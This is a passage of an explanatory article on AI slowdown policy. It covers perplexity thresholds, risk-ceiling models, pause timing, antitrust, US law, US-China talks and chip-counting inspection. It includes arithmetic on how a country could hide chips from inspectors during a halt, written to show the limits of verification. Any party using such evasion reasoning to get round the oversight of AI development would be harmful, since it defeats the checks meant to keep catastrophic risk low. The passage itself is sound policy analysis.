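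A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering the score, so a company could stop pretraining at the limit and keep improving its model through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's summer pauses halted reinforcement learning, which a perplexity limit would not have restricted. There is also a lowest possible score, because some text is impossible to predict, but nobody knows what it is. If it were 0.60, a drop from 0.70 to 0.65 would look minor but close half the remaining gap.

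Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who doubts it is exactly right for pacing but prefers it to counting computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

OpenAI's proposal is much vaguer about enforcement than about measurement. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI was more specific in 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* suggested a limit on how much frontier AI could improve each year and an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ideas could fit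 together, since Amodei has welcomed the perplexity measure. But he would have the law decide what happens at a threshold, while OpenAI's statement leaves that to standards shared by developers.

### Promising both safety and speed

Governments would probably want a rule that kept danger low without letting a foreign rival take the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both. A risk ceiling would cap the chance of catastrophe at roughly 1% per month. A development deadline would require each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

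The answer depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured. In Gan's main example, the last model of an 18-month takeoff would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows if researchers learned nothing about safety. To meet the ceiling, they would need to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. The company would have at most 30 months, including the 12 months of delay.

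If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30), no rule could meet the limits on both danger and delay. At half the assumed productivity, the safety work alone would take 34 months. The regulator would have to accept more danger or a longer delay, and might not find out which until development was well under way.

Gan also finds a plan that comes close to this theoretical minimum. The company puts all its computing power into safety for a year, then develops AI on its original schedule, a year late. Because its computing power quadruples during that year, the company needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research. This works as long as the productivity of safety research is within 21% of the minimum, or about 69% of what Gan assumes. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with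 75% at full speed.

The plan costs customers 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but the timing of that loss is a bigger problem than its size. In the version with an 8% risk, they get no service for the first two years. No private company could easily survive that, and the main reason to think a pause would be cheap is that existing models would stay on sale, which they would not in this case. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning is enough, and customers lose only 4.1% of the five-year value.

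The numbers again come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The result more likely to hold up is that lawmakers can't set both the level of danger and the date unless they already know something about how well safety research works. A ceiling on the chance of catastrophe also requires somebody to measure that chance, while a regulator enforcing a plain pause only has to check that nobody is training.

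### When to stop

People who support a halt still disagree about when it should happen. Häggström wants one now. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and argues that only stopping is safe if the driver can't see the edge. After Amodei's first essay, he thought Amodei's proposal amounted to slowing to 50 km/h, but after the second he revised this to 85.

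Pachocki and Amodei would continue AI development until developers reach a threshold they aren't ready for. Amodei opposes an early stop because he thinks researchers need to study dangerous abilities in models that have them. The poor visibility Häggström describes is a problem for this view, because a threshold helps only if people can see it coming, and OpenAI doesn't know what its next models will be able to do.

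Nick Bostrom argued for a third option in a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people alive now, nearly all of whom will die within a century without a major medical advance. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly to general AI, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Safety research would be most productive during that pause, because researchers could examine the system itself.

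About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.0625% of the population a month. On the simplifying assumption that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, a month's delay is worthwhile for people now alive only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.0625 percentage points.

Suppose the risk is 10%. If early safety research would take ten years to halve it, the first month of waiting lowers the risk by 0.058 percentage points, which isn't quite enough to justify the wait. If research on the finished system would halve it every six months, the first month lowers it by 1.1 percentage points, and the pause should last about two years. Anyone who gives weight to future generations should wait longer in both cases, because a delay would take almost nothing from those generations compared with extinction, which would take everything.

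The calculation leaves out any danger from general AI during the pause. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan weighs the same considerations and adds that a late pause can't undo a catastrophe or a breach of the ceiling that has already happened. Bostrom himself warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

A late pause would also be the hardest to maintain, because general AI would already exist, the gains from breaking the pause would be greatest and, in a slow takeoff, much of the economy would depend on AI. Plan A has the same weakness, since the United States and China sign their agreement in 2029 but don't pause until 2035. Bostrom's argument supports pausing late more than it supports waiting to prepare for a pause. Governments could set up inspections and legal powers years before they meant to use them, and anyone who shares Häggström's view would want those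 powers even sooner.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Until governments act, the companies might try to agree among themselves, but this could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to hold back new models might violate it. Amodei wrote in September that some of the coordination that would help most is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

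Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society said that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful.

Regulators have also acted against companies that jointly slowed a technology. The American government sued the country's largest carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A judge might treat AI developers more leniently because they would be holding back a danger, whereas the carmakers held back something that protected the public. But executives can't count on that, and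 American companies that lose such cases can owe three times the damage they caused.

Each AI company may legally stop on its own and publish its reasons, and companies may lobby together for a law that would bind them all. Congress could exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law. The government could also sponsor an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies in an approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. It did this for medical supplies in 2020. Whether a slowdown would qualify is untested, and an administration that opposes slowing down is unlikely to try.

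A legal requirement avoids the problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. This gives companies that want a pause a reason to ask for regulation, besides the cynical one that it might keep out competitors.

### American law

No federal law written for AI allows an official to stop a training run. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state halt development. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which Anthropic takes in every seven minutes or less at its October run rate.

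Much of the argument in Washington is about whether a federal law should replace state laws like this one. In 2025, some politicians tried to block state regulation without replacing it with federal rules. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise what it said about state laws, UA.News reports. Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further. He also says that companies that obey the law should still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause through carelessness.

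Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. A Congress more open to them would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. The proposals range widely, from Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence to the companies' own plans, which would let development continue.

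A law on testing or reporting seems much more likely to pass soon than one granting the power to halt training. The testing or reporting law could still help prepare for a halt, because regulators need to know about an incident before they can act on it.

### Washington and Beijing

American law can't stop a Chinese developer. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the White House announced further talks and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Axios reported that the talks would be called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei has praised the hotline.

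The hotline would help with a trigger based on incidents, because two countries can't both stop after an accident only one of them knows about. But neither country has promised to limit its AI, and the hotline doesn't let either inspect the other's laboratories.

Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei is asking Congress for three bills on chips, one of which, the Chip Security Act, would make exporters verify the location of chips they sell abroad. The two aims are in tension because a larger lead would give American developers more time to pause, but China may see little point in a halt that would keep it in second place.

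### Checking a halt by counting chips

Any agreement with China would depend on whether each side could catch the other cheating. Inspectors can observe data centres, though not ideas. In Plan A, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres that house them. Training may take place only in audited data centres, and researchers have to work openly.

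Suppose a country has five million advanced chips and hides 1% of them. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and does useful work 40% of the time, the 50,000 hidden chips do 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations would take them about 290 days and use around 75 megawatts of power, as much as a fair-sized town. It would be hard to conceal that much power use for that long. But if researchers found a way to train the same model with a third of the calculations, the run would take about 96 days. If such improvements continued, inspectors would have to catch smaller hidden data centres each year.

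If developers could keep selling existing models during a halt, inspectors would have to check what the declared chips were doing as well as count them. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are working on. Developers would log each training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run to see whether the records matched. Reinforcement learning would probably be harder to police than pretraining, because the model spends much of the training producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

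Whether an agreement lasts could depend on how much monitoring costs. In the example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, both countries have reason to cooperate for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost removes the reason to cooperate from the start.

### The power to say no

A government that could inspect every large data centre and forbid any training run would have enormous power over an industry that might soon dominate the economy. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expects that if only companies with large legal teams can follow the rules, the rules will protect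 the companies that helped write them.

Officials could abuse this power. A president might use it to punish a company that criticised him, or approve a friendly company's model while holding up its rival's. A government might stop private developers and go on building more powerful AI for its army and police. If an international body held the power, citizens would find it even harder to remove the people in charge. OpenAI's statement says that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power, and a halt would restrict that competition.

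Defenders of regulation can answer that the race to build AI concentrates power too. A handful of executives already set its pace, voters can't remove them, and one of them might come to control a technology that no government could resist. Le Pogam's objection is a reason to compare the power regulation would concentrate with the power the race would concentrate, since power may not be spread widely without regulation either.

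A power to forbid is also narrower than a power to build. Aviation regulators could ground the 737 MAX, but that didn't give them the right to operate the planes. A law could keep the power narrow by making the regulator publish its reasons, letting companies appeal to a court, and requiring legislators to renew the power every few years. Amodei's plan to license independent testers and leave states free to pass their own laws would divide authority further. A law could also protect small companies by exempting models well below the frontier, as OpenAI proposed in 2023.

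None of this helps much if a government exempts itself. A halt that bound Anthropic and Google but let the Pentagon continue training would leave fewer developers in the race but make the winner more dangerous. The same inspectors would need access to government data centres. Any government will resist that, but an agreement with China would require it anyway. Plan A requires this openness from both the US and China, which may be one reason its own supporters think it unlikely to happen.
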